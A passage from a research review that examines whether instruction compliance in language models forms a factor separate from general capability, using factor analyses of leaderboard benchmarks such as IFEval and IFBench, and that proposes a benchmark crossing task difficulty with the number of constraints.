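| LiveCodeBench | Coding | 0.926 | 14% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.922 | 15% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 | 23% |
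| AIME 2025 | Competition math | 0.870 | 24% |
| **IFBench** | **Following checkable instructions** | **0.861** | **26%** |
| Terminal-Bench | Work at a command line | 0.834 | 30% |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 0.825 | 32% |
| τ²-bench | Customer service with tools | 0.818 | 33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.768 | 41% |

IFBench does not stand out. Its loading is in the middle of the table, and four of the nine other benchmarks have more unexplained variance.

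Multiplying two benchmarks' loadings gives the correlation between them that the one-factor model implies. IFBench should correlate at 0.861 × 0.818 = 0.70 with τ²-bench and at 0.861 × 0.943 = 0.81 with GPQA, while the two agent benchmarks should correlate at only 0.68. A model's score on GPQA, which tests graduate science, should therefore be a fairly good guide to how well it follows instructions on IFBench. The actual correlations could differ somewhat from these predictions. For example, if IFBench and τ²-bench correlated well above 0.70, they would share something beyond the general factor, possibly compliance.

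The general factor may include some instruction compliance as well as task competence, because format requirements and rules that determine the correct result can both affect task scores.

### The one-indicator problem

The analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues cannot rule out a separate compliance factor, because it has only one benchmark that would clearly reveal it. Suppose there is a compliance trait *c*, unrelated to general ability *g*, that affects IFBench and none of the other nine benchmarks:

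IFBench score = 0.861*g* + *kc* + *e*

The correlation between IFBench and GPQA is 0.861 × 0.943 whatever the value of *k*, because GPQA does not depend on *c*. The same is true of the other eight correlations. The data show only that *k*² and the variance of *e* add up to 0.26. The table of loadings and the single factor would be the same whether compliance does not exist as a separate trait (*k* = 0) or accounts for about 20% of the variance in IFBench scores (*k* = 0.45).

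Rerunning IFBench would help a little by measuring its reliability. If that were 0.95, about 21 of the 26 points would be stable differences between models rather than random error. But those differences could still come from IFBench's particular constraints or its scorer. A researcher needs more tests that depend on compliance to separate a compliance trait from the quirks of one test.

With a second compliance test, the researcher could calculate the product of the two tests' loadings on *c* from how much their correlation exceeds what *g* predicts. With a third, the researcher could solve for each loading separately, as in the coding, science and service example. Factor analysts therefore generally want at least three tests for each factor.

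Adding tests might not change the result of a standard parallel analysis, though. Two tests like IFBench that shared all of their unexplained 26% of variance could raise the second eigenvalue to 0.52 at most, while the second eigenvalue of shuffled data would be above 1. At least four such tests would be needed to exceed 1. Checking the correlation between two tests directly is much more sensitive. If they shared only the general factor, two tests with loadings of 0.861 would correlate at 0.74, and with 156 models a researcher could detect a fairly modest excess over that.

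### Another lone test of instruction following

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) has the same limit, though it uses different data. Federiakin fitted one factor to the scores of 1,543 models on the six benchmarks of the second Hugging Face leaderboard, which covers open models. One of the six was IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, such as ending a reply with a given phrase.

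IFEval's loading was 0.59, so the general factor left about 66% of its variance unexplained, compared with 26% for IFBench. A low loading is not enough to show that instruction following is partly separate from competence, because the hardest math problems had an even lower loading, 0.51, and solving them clearly takes competence. The two analyses also used different tests and models, so the gap between 66% and 26% could have several causes.

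After accounting for general ability, Federiakin found that IFEval correlated at −0.21 with GPQA and at −0.16 with MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories. He suggests that IFEval rewards attention to the form of an answer, while the other two require understanding its content. But after he corrected the multiple-choice scores for guessing, he no longer needed to include the correlation with GPQA, and the one with MuSR shrank to −0.11. These correlations are too fragile to show a trade-off between following instructions and understanding content.

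IFEval's residual correlation with math was positive, at 0.12. Federiakin attributes this to technical notation such as LaTeX, which is used to write equations. Method variance is another possible explanation, because IFEval and the math test require written answers while the other four benchmarks are mostly multiple choice. This correlation also dropped out after the correction for guessing.

In the first version of the same leaderboard, a single factor had loadings of 0.65 to 0.997 on all six benchmarks across 3,792 models, but it fitted the correlations badly. Its RMSEA, a standard measure of misfit, was 0.304, while Federiakin accepts values below 0.08. Tests can therefore have a lot in common, as high loadings show, even when one factor is not enough to explain their correlations.

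### Eight factors from 44 tasks

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, one of which was named "instruction following and generation". Even with that many tasks, the evidence that this is a separate compliance factor is thin. Its strongest listed loadings are 0.33 and −0.32, so it explains only about a tenth of the variance even in the tasks most strongly related to it. One of its tasks tests whether models can answer questions without repeating common falsehoods, which is closer to truthfulness than to compliance. Language models named the factors by summarizing each factor's main tasks.

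The eight factors also do not contradict the single factor found by Haznitrama and colleagues. Maimon and colleagues used a looser rule to choose the number of factors, keeping those with eigenvalues above 1 and aiming to explain 85% of the variance. They also treated the factors as uncorrelated, and a researcher can rotate the loadings to make factors easier to interpret without changing how well they fit the data.

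Two invented tests show how much difference this makes:

| | Loadings before rotation | Loadings after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.85 and 0.28 |
| Test 2 | 0.80 and −0.40 | 0.28 and 0.85 |
| Implied correlation | 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 | 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 |

Before rotation, the tests seem to share a strong general ability and differ on a smaller contrast, but after rotation each seems to measure its own skill. Rotation doesn't change the correlation between the tests, so the data can't be used to choose between the two descriptions. A paper that reports several rotated factors may therefore have found the same general ability as one that reports a single factor.

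All eight factors reappeared with little change when Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random. But dividing performance into skills did not help predict human preferences. Across 13 models, an average of the eight skill scores correlated at 0.73 with human preference ratings, while a plain average of the task scores correlated at about 0.86.

### A deep or contingent general ability

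Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines why one dimension captures so much of the variation in scores. It applies principal component analysis to the data behind Epoch's capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The first component explains about half of the variance and gives positive weight to every benchmark listed. The second component, which is borderline in a parallel analysis, gives positive weight to agent tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weight to vision and very hard math.

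The five models with the highest scores on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Many models had no score on some benchmarks, and Epoch filled the gaps with scores from similar models. Filling them this way probably makes models look more alike than they are and could inflate the first component.

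Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, tasks that look unrelated depend on one underlying ability, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced math.

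If the general factor is deep, a laboratory that made its agents more competent would also make them better at following rules, without separate training. If it is contingent, IFBench could load on it at 0.861 merely because the laboratories with the best science and coding training also invest the most in instruction following. The Qwen2.5-7B model that improved at math but became less compliant after further training fits the contingent explanation better, although the other three models in that experiment lost little compliance.

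Epoch suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and checking whether it tracks general capability. The cognitive tests by Haznitrama and colleagues are fairly close to such a benchmark. Their combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks across ten models, which favors the deep view. But their visual pattern puzzles correlated with that average at only 0.09. With ten models, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the puzzles could be unrelated to general capability or fairly strongly correlated with it.

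### Does the general factor change over time?

If the general factor is contingent, it could weaken as developers specialize, and Krakauer argues that it already has. The first component explained 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to laboratories moving from a common approach of building ever larger models to specialized designs and training.

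Seven models are too few to establish a decline of 15 points. Shuffling the data removed any real correlations, yet with seven models and five benchmarks, the first component still reached 58% of the variance in one shuffle out of 20. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so models' scores may have clustered near the maximum on some benchmarks, which would lower correlations. Krakauer calls the results provisional because of the small samples.

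A more solid result is that the general improvement of models over time inflates the general factor but does not create it. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in individual benchmarks. After Krakauer removed this trend from the scores of all 19 models, every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%.

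Krakauer's five-benchmark analysis doesn't address whether compliance has become more or less tied to competence. It leaves out IFEval because Krakauer had IFEval scores for only four of the 39 models collected.

### The objection that it is only model size

Kearns makes the more damaging claim that the general factor is a proxy for model size. Larger models do better on most tests, so size alone could make all the scores rise together. Researchers using factor analysis would then mistake the effect of size, which developers choose and already know, for a general ability. The usual form of factor analysis doesn't account for size, perhaps because human test-takers have no equivalent of a published parameter count.

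Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language puzzles. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that all five explained. Model size predicted 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes two changes. It lets size influence every factor,

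factor score = *w* × log(number of parameters) + remainder

and it transforms the test scores to follow an S-shaped curve, since scores rise slowly near the guessing rate and again near the maximum. The dominant factor then disappears, leaving two large factors and a smaller one. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory.

His own comparison undermines this conclusion, because he also fitted a version with the transformed scores but without size:

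| Version | Largest factors' shares of explained variance | RMSEA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor analysis | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Transformed scores only | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Transformed scores and size | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

The dominant factor had already split before size was added to the model, so the transformation must have caused the split. Adding size improved two measures that balance fit against complexity, which suggests that size belongs in the model, but it barely changed the factors. Kearns's factors can also correlate with one another, so a general ability could still underlie them.

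Other results in the thesis support this. When Kearns removed the effect of model size from each set of questions, the average correlation between them fell by about a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.48. He also used each method to predict the best models' scores on questions left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, but both did far better than size alone, so they must capture more than the parameter count.

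Model size is clearly one cause of the general factor, so it is worth controlling for when comparing competence with compliance. Suppose IFBench and GPQA each correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Controlling for size would lower their implied correlation from 0.81 to (0.81 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.63. The two would still be related, but the weaker correlation would leave more room for a separate compliance trait.

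This check is hard to run on all the leading models because, as Maimon and colleagues note, developers of proprietary models mostly do not disclose their sizes. Kearns's data cannot settle the question either, since BIG-Bench Hard does not test instruction following. Model families with published sizes are better suited to the check. In the Qwen3.5 sentiment experiment, for example, compliance rose steeply with size while accuracy hardly changed, a difference that a single general factor would not reveal.

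## Factor analyses in which instruction following stands apart

Results on the individual items of an instruction-following test might reveal a separate compliance trait, which a single total score cannot. IFEval, the test of checkable instructions on the second Hugging Face leaderboard, has more than 500 prompts. One is a request for a summary of at least 300 words without commas. If models that obey one of these prompts also tend to obey the others, by more than their general ability predicts, then IFEval measures something besides general ability.

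### The bifactor model

A bifactor model assumes that each item depends on a general factor and on one other factor, which it shares only with items from the same benchmark:

score on item *j* = *λⱼg* + *μⱼs* + *eⱼ*

Here *g* is a model's general ability, *s* is its standing on the factor specific to that benchmark, and *eⱼ* covers everything peculiar to the item. Each item has a general loading *λⱼ* and a specific loading *μⱼ*. The general and specific factors are assumed to be mutually uncorrelated.

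Suppose two IFEval items each have a general loading of 0.5 and a specific loading of 0.6. They should correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.61. A math item with a general loading of 0.5 should correlate with either of them at only 0.25, because it shares only *g* with them. The extra 0.36 in the correlation between the IFEval items indicates a factor specific to IFEval.

This solves half of the one-indicator problem, because hundreds of items let a researcher tell stable differences between models from random error. But *s* contains whatever the IFEval items have in common, which could be a tendency to comply, skill at counting words, a quirk of the checking program, or the way the leaderboard presented the prompts.

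### Six benchmarks, item by item

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to about 88 million answers from the leaderboard. The data cover 4,287 submissions up to March 2025 and the same six benchmarks as Federiakin's analysis of totals. Fitting every item at once would take too much computation, so they drew 400 small random samples of items and fitted six competing structures to each.

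They also repeated the fits after shuffling the items, so that each "benchmark" became a random mixture of questions. The table shows the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a structure fits the data than a model in which the items are unrelated. A perfect fit scores 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

| Structure | CFI, true benchmarks | CFI, shuffled items |
|---|---|---|
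| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.344 | 0.113 |
| One general factor | 0.760 | Not applicable |
| General factor acting through six benchmark factors | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.804 | 0.779 |
| Bifactor | 0.843 | 0.797 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.886 | 0.869 |

The last structure fit best but predicted held-out answers much less accurately, so Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor model.

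The shuffled column gives reason not to read too much into that choice. The bifactor model beats a single general factor by 0.083, and 0.037 of that advantage remains when the groups are random, so nearly half of it comes from the model's flexibility. By RMSEA, which penalizes complexity, almost none remains (0.058 against 0.059). The real benchmark groups do carry information, but a good fit alone is poor evidence for six separate traits. The shuffle also mixes all six benchmarks, so it does not test whether IFEval's items in particular belong together.

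With general ability removed, the specific factor for IFEval had a reliability of 0.68 and the one for math 0.62, while the other four were between 0.25 and 0.29. Something about IFEval consistently separates models of equal general ability, and does so more clearly than anything in the tests of knowledge or reasoning.

### What moves the IFEval factor

The researchers then predicted each factor from the number of parameters, the type of training and a few other labels. The table gives the effects of a tenfold increase in parameters and of their "chat template"/IFT label (IFT is instruction fine-tuning). The figures in brackets show how stable each effect was across samples of items, where 1 is the most stable.

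| Factor | Tenfold more parameters | "Chat template"/IFT label |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | +1.05 (0.97) | −0.22 (0.86) |
| IFEval | −0.08 (0.39) | +1.82 (0.99) |
| Math | +0.13 (0.18) | +0.29 (0.86) |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.52 (0.57) | +0.08 (0.19) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 (0.05) | −0.03 (0.05) |
| GPQA | +0.07 (0.20) | −0.66 (0.44) |
| MuSR | +0.04 (0.07) | −1.03 (0.47) |

Larger models still do better on IFEval, because general ability rises with size and IFEval scores also depend on general ability. But size has almost no effect on the part of the score specific to IFEval, so the objection that the general factor is largely model size does not apply to that part.

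The label's effect on IFEval is very large. For right-or-wrong items, the bifactor model takes the form

P = σ(*aⱼg* + *cⱼs* − *bⱼ*)

where *bⱼ* is the item's difficulty, and *aⱼ* and *cⱼ* set how strongly the two factors matter. If *cⱼ* is 1, raising *s* by 1.82 lifts a 40% chance of passing an item to about 80%.

MuSR, the test of reasoning over long stories, moves in the opposite direction. Hardy and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off, in which the techniques that make models better at following instructions subtly impair flexible, "soft" reasoning. The evidence from MuSR is fairly weak, because the effect's stability is only 0.47 and the MuSR factor is one of the unreliable ones. Hardy and colleagues also describe that factor as falling slightly with size, but their estimate is +0.04, with a stability close to zero.

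### Training or prompting?

The suggested trade-off is about training, but the chat-template label records how the leaderboard prompted a model, which often goes together with how its developers trained it. A chat template wraps a prompt in markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply should begin. According to Hugging Face's *FAQ*, people who submit a model can choose whether the leaderboard uses a template, and the setting switches on automatically for chat models. The type of training is a separate category.

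Prompting alone can change IFEval scores a lot. *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (Towards Data Science, 2024) ran seven chat models on IFEval with and without their templates, and all seven scored higher with them. Zephyr-7b-beta had the largest gain, reported as 39%, but still came last. The margins of error were small compared with the gains. Each model had the same weights in both runs, so training cannot explain the difference.

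The training categories in *AI Cartography* support the same conclusion. After controlling for the template label, the estimates for IFEval's own factor were −0.84 for chat models and −0.86 for models with pretraining only, relative to the same baseline. If instruction training itself accounted for this factor, chat models should be far ahead. On MuSR's factor, chat models were only 0.18 below the pretrained ones, while the template label was associated with a drop of 1.03.

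This is not conclusive, because the template setting and the training category overlap too much for a regression to separate their effects cleanly. Many models in the "fine-tuned" and "merged" categories have presumably had instruction training too, so template use may be a better sign of instruction training than the official category.

The setting also reflects people's choices. On the leaderboard's forum, Etherll complained in *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation* that a model's scores fell sharply after a rerun with the template on. The maintainers answered that the leaderboard counted only the latest evaluation, whichever setting it used. In *Updated "use_chat_template" to false*, another user, pankajmathur, asked for a model to be evaluated without the template, and a maintainer accepted the change. If submitters tend to pick the setting that gives the better average, the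 scores partly determine the setting that is supposed to explain them.

A rough calculation shows how much of the variance in the IFEval factor could come from template use. Suppose half the entries used a template, and the standard deviation within each half was one unit. A gap of 1.82 between the halves would add 0.25 × 1.82² = 0.83 to the variance, or about 45% of the new total. Hardy and colleagues prove more generally that if a trait outside the model, such as "format adherence" or prompting style, affects several items, those items will correlate more than the model's factors predict.

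Some of this may not be method variance. Without its template, a chat model may treat the prompt as text to continue, and adding the template may only reveal a tendency to follow instructions that the model already has. A template would probably help a model with no instruction training much less. But when one model ran with a template and another without, the difference between their IFEval scores reflects the template setting as well as the models.

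The MuSR result may have a similar explanation. The label is associated with higher factor scores on the two tests that require written answers, IFEval and math, and lower ones on two of the mostly multiple-choice tests, GPQA and MuSR. Scores on the other two tests barely differ. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates*, using a template in the software that runs the leaderboard's tests removes the usual space before the answer and turns worked examples into a conversation. This could lower a multiple-choice score without any loss of reasoning. Running the same models on MuSR with and without a template would test the idea directly, but until then the trade-off is a guess.

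### Thousands of entries, far fewer models

The 4,287 entries are also not fully independent, because many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication. Their regression accounts for differences between the contributors who submitted models, but not for similarities between models that different contributors built from the same base model.

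At the coarsest level, they sort the entries into 54 architecture families. If the families were equal in size and entries within a family correlated at 0.5, the entries would carry about as much information as 107 independent models. The usual formula divides the number of entries by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the family size and *r* the correlation. The 0.5 is an illustrative value, not an estimate, but even a modest correlation would greatly reduce the effective sample size.

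### A causal chain from reasoning to math

The dependence on base models can also be useful. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) analysed the six benchmark totals of over 1,500 models from the same leaderboard. They treat the base model as a common cause of all the scores and compare its fine-tuned versions. They report that general problem-solving raises instruction following, which in turn raises mathematical reasoning.

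A correlation does not normally have a direction, since "A raises B" and "B raises A" can produce the same figure. To get one, Jin and colleagues rely on several assumptions:

- Among versions of one base model, each capability is a weighted sum of the capabilities that cause it, plus an independent part. The weights can differ from one base model to another.
- Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of the capabilities, and these weights are the same for every base model.
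- The independent parts have no common cause. Independent component analysis, the technique that extracts them, also needs all but one of them to depart from a bell curve.

The researchers apply independent component analysis separately to the versions of each base model. They try every ordering of the extracted components and keep the one for which a single set of benchmark weights best fits all the base models. The variation between base models determines the direction of the chain.

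Their main analysis used versions of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The general capability correlated strongly with BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, the next capability with IFEval, and the last with the hardest math problems. As in *AI Cartography*, one factor is largely specific to IFEval.

Even if every assumption holds, these factors can be defined in more than one way that fits the data equally well. Suppose reasoning raises instruction following with a weight of 0.5 in one base model and 0.3 in another. Redefining instruction following as the old factor minus 0.3 times reasoning would change the weights to 0.2 and 0 without changing the fit. The method can therefore show how the link differs between base models, but not how strong it is in any one of them. The redefined factor is also close to what a bifactor model would treat as specific to IFEval, so the two studies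 disagree less than the claims "reasoning causes instruction following" and "instruction following is separate from general ability" suggest.

The link from reasoning to instruction following is also fragile. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the first factor turned into a contrast between general reasoning and IFEval. The instruction-following and math factors stayed much the same, and the researchers consider the link between those two more robust.

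But that link depends on the assumption of no common cause, which the template setting could violate. In *AI Cartography*, the label was associated with higher scores on both IFEval and math. If some versions of a base model ran with a template and others without, the two scores would rise together even if neither capability affected the other.

A small experiment partly answers this objection. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned three of the base models on roughly 500 IFEval instructions, and the models' scores on the hardest math problems rose by what the researchers call a non-negligible amount. They suggest that some math gains after such training come from better instruction following, not better reasoning. That would make sense if the math scorer rejects correct answers that are in the wrong format. But fine-tuning can also change other things, so the experiment does not isolate the instruction-following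 factor.

The chain does not predict that training on math will improve compliance, so it is compatible with the Qwen2.5-7B experiment by Fu and colleagues, in which extra math training made the model less compliant. However, a simple chain would not predict that drop either.

### Two dimensions from 16 benchmarks

Ai2, a non-profit AI laboratory, used many more safety tests and found no separate dimension for instruction following. Its *BenchMIRT* (2026) is a multidimensional version of item response theory, which estimates several abilities for each model and how strongly each question depends on each ability. Ai2 fitted it to the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without labelling the benchmarks by topic. It found two dimensions, general reasoning and safety, and found both again when it repeated the analysis from scratch.

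| Benchmark | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.94 | −0.20 |
| GPQA | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| **IFEval** | **0.72** | **−0.34** |
| MATH | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| MuSR | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.32 | −0.90 |

HarmBench and the jailbreak tests, on which a higher score means a safer model, all correlate strongly and negatively with the safety dimension, so low values on that dimension apparently mean safer behaviour. IFEval's correlation of −0.34 would then mean that models that followed instructions better were, if anything, slightly safer.

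Ai2 counts IFEval as aligned with its goal of measuring general reasoning, but a correlation of 0.72 means reasoning accounts for about 52% of the variance in IFEval scores. If the reasoning and safety dimensions are uncorrelated, safety accounts for another 12%, leaving more than a third unexplained. That remainder could easily include a stable component specific to IFEval.

The remainder alone does not prove that such a part exists, because MuSR's remainder is even larger and nobody concludes that MuSR measures a separate trait. The reliabilities from *AI Cartography* help distinguish the two benchmarks. After general ability was removed, answers to IFEval items were still fairly consistent with one another, but answers to MuSR items were not.

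BenchMIRT was also unlikely to find an instruction-following dimension. IFEval's 541 prompts would make up less than 2% of the questions, while safety had ten benchmarks. Ai2 notes that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general doubt about the statistics, because AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data for which researchers developed the standard estimation methods. A school test might have thousands of pupils and 50 questions, whereas BenchMIRT has 100 models and 34,000 questions.

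### Why the studies differ

| Study | Models | Data | Place of IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and colleagues | About 4,300 leaderboard entries | Items from 6 benchmarks | Own factor beside a general one |
| Jin and colleagues | Versions of 4 base models in the main analysis | Totals on 6 benchmarks | Middle of a chain of three factors |
| Ai2 | 100 open-weight models | Items from 16 benchmarks | Mostly part of reasoning |

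Much of the disagreement arises because the methods estimate different things. The bifactor model gives every benchmark its own factor in advance, then estimates how much variance that factor explains. BenchMIRT fits the few dimensions that best explain all the answers, and these will rarely include a factor that matters for only one test in 16. An IFEval score can correlate at 0.72 with reasoning and still have a stable part that is unrelated to reasoning.

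Item-level data can also help distinguish a trait from noise. The analysis of 156 models used ten benchmark totals, so the variance in IFBench that the general factor left unexplained could have been either. Jin's team also worked with totals but compensated by comparing base models, which required much stronger assumptions.

The range of models probably matters as much as the method. Versions of one base model differ little in general ability, so the effects of fine-tuning will stand out. For example, general ability might account for half the variance in IFEval scores across all models. If that variance is only a quarter as large among versions of one base model, and the remaining variance is unchanged, general ability's share drops to 0.125 / 0.625, or 20%. The leaderboard also includes models with no instruction training, which would make instruction following look more distinct than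 it would among finished commercial models.

The two studies that give IFEval its own factor do not independently confirm each other, because both use the same leaderboard, the same test and probably many of the same models. They support the conclusion that IFEval scores contain a stable part that general ability does not explain, but not the broader conclusion that models have a general trait of compliance. An unknown share of that stable part comes from prompt format.

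None of the three studies tests agents. All three measure instruction following with IFEval, which scores single written replies against rules about length, punctuation and layout. No model has to use a tool, remember a rule over a long conversation or get a customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking. The models are also old, since Ai2's panel and the data in *AI Cartography* both end in March 2025. An agent's harness controls how the rules reach the model and much else, so it could affect a compliance factor even more than a chat template does.

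## Designing a benchmark that can separate the two

The factor analyses of instruction following reused benchmarks built for other purposes, so their tasks, rules and prompt formats were already fixed. A benchmark built to separate compliance from competence could vary task difficulty and the number of rules independently, and measure each construct several times. The design below is a proposal, but researchers have already tried most of its parts.

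### Crossing difficulty with the number of constraints

The tasks come in three levels of difficulty, and each agent attempts every task four times, with 0, 5, 10 and 20 constraints attached. Nothing else about the task changes. This avoids a problem with *CRM-Agent-Bench*, where the tasks with prohibitions and the tasks without them were different tasks. The corners of the grid are the most informative:

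| | No constraints | Twenty constraints |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy task** | Shows whether the agent can work in the harness at all | Measures compliance, because nearly every agent can do the work |
| **Hard task** | Measures competence, because there are no added rules to break | Shows whether work and rules interfere with each other |

Mittal's *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) used a similar design for single prompts. One experiment combined 1, 2, 3 or 5 formatting rules with 0, 1 or 3 arithmetic problems, and programs scored the rules and the answers separately. Another gave three models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with and without one formatting rule. The last column below is calculated from the two columns before it, because strict success can't exceed the lower of the two rates or fall below their sum minus 100%.

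| Model | Accuracy, no rule | Accuracy, one rule | Compliance, same condition | Possible strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82.2% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 71–77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 71.3% | 93.3% | 65–71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 77.8% | 68.4% | 92.2% | 61–68% |

Adding work can also reduce compliance. When Mittal appended five arithmetic problems to prompts that already contained a formatting rule, compliance fell from 86–89% to 67–72%. Stating the rule prominently and repeating a reminder at the end raised compliance to 93–100%. The benchmark therefore has to present its rules the same way in every cell of the grid, or the wording could cause differences between cells.

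It is better to make tasks harder by lengthening the work than by adding rules. *Anchor* (2026) generated 300 business-software tasks whose preset difficulty levels worked for three kinds of harness. Coding agents, for example, solved 70.5% of the easy tasks and 22.3% of the hard ones when given five attempts. But the agents failed the harder tasks mainly by violating explicit constraints, so a harder task in that benchmark is also a stricter test of compliance. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) comes close to changing only the length of the work, by giving agents between 1 and 21 hidden slots to fill.

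### Two agents that tie at ten constraints

Suppose Agent X completes 90% of tasks and keeps each constraint with a probability of 0.95. Agent Y completes only 60% but keeps each constraint with a probability of 0.99. If all these events are independent, an agent with completion rate *p* and compliance *q* per constraint has the following strict success rate with *k* constraints:

S(*k*) = *p* × *q*^*k*

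| Constraints | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% |
| 5 | 70% | 57% |
| 10 | 54% | 54% |
| 20 | 32% | 49% |

Agents X and Y would tie on a benchmark with ten constraints in every task. With no constraints, Agent X would lead by 30 points, and with twenty, Agent Y would lead by 17. All three results are correct, but the ranking depends on the number of constraints, which the designer may have chosen without much thought.

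Each curve starts at the agent's completion rate, and its rate of decline gives the agent's compliance. Agent X's score falls from 90% to 32% over twenty constraints, so its compliance rate per constraint is (0.32 / 0.90)^(1/20), or about 0.95. Together, the two curves show that Agent X is the better choice for a buyer whose policy has five rules but the worse choice for one whose policy has twenty, which no single one of these scores would show.

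Real agents won't follow the formula exactly. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints and found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. But in the pooled results for eight constraints, models satisfied about 41% of individual constraints and satisfied all eight 5.7% of the time, while independence would predict less than 0.1% (0.41⁸). Much of the gap probably comes from averaging across models, because a few strong models can account for most of the perfect responses.

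The same thing happens with fewer constraints. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations with one to three formatting constraints. The models kept at most 40% of the individual constraints on average. If they kept each one independently, about 6% of responses with three constraints would be perfect, but the observed rate was 12.5%. It therefore makes sense to fit a separate curve to each agent and let rules differ in difficulty.

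### When constraints reduce ability

The simple formula also assumes that constraints never make the work itself harder. The MMLU results suggest that they can, as do the SustainScore losses described earlier. (Some of Mittal's losses could come from the scorer, if a formatting rule made the answer letter harder to find.) To allow for this, let *s* be the share of its completion rate that an agent retains with each added constraint:

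S(*k*) = *p* × *s*^*k* × *q*^*k*

Strict success alone can't separate *s* from *q*. For example, a third agent, Agent Z, might keep every rule but lose 5% of its remaining completions with each added constraint. Its strict success would be 90%, 54% and 32% at zero, ten and twenty constraints, the same as Agent X's. But with twenty constraints, Agent X still completes 90% of tasks, while Agent Z would complete 32%. Scoring completion separately in every run is enough to tell them apart.

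A fuller model has one equation for finishing the task and another for keeping rule *j*:

log-odds of completion = *θ* − *b* − *γk*

log-odds of keeping rule *j* = *φ* − *rⱼ* − *ηk* − *δb*

Here *θ* is the agent's competence, *φ* is its compliance, *b* is the task's difficulty and *rⱼ* is the rule's difficulty. The "constraints reduce ability" term is *γk*. The other two terms allow compliance to fall as rules accumulate (*ηk*) and as the task gets harder (*δb*).

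The crossed design lets us estimate all of these parameters. The runs without constraints determine *θ*, and the decline in completion as constraints are added to the same tasks determines *γ*. The easy tasks provide most of the information about *φ* and *η*, and comparing them with the hard tasks gives *δ*. To control for prompt length, prompts with fewer constraints should include neutral text as long as the constraints they omit.

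Published results on *η* conflict. Vasileva found that the pass rate for individual constraints fell by about 8% (relative) with each added constraint, roughly 72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1). Xu and colleagues saw no clear decline, but they tested at most three constraints. Testing up to twenty should show whether the decline continues.

### Rules that can be counted

Twenty constraints are twice the load of ten only if the constraints are comparable. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) argues that a count of instructions can measure load only if the instructions are indivisible, independent and similar to each other. To meet these conditions, Kutomanov uses rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 of these rules at once while making 95% of the replacements correctly.

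Such rules are easy to count but have little in common with getting an explicit yes from a customer. Realistic rules seem better for an agent benchmark. Designers could write 20 compatible rules for each task and put them in random order, then use the first five for the five-constraint version and the first ten for the ten-constraint version. Across tasks, the rules should be balanced so that each kind appears equally often at every count.

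Without this balancing, differences in rule difficulty can change the curve. In *VCIFBench* (2026), a test of instructions about videos, Gemini 3 Pro did better with five constraints than with four. The four-constraint prompts happened to contain harder kinds of rules.

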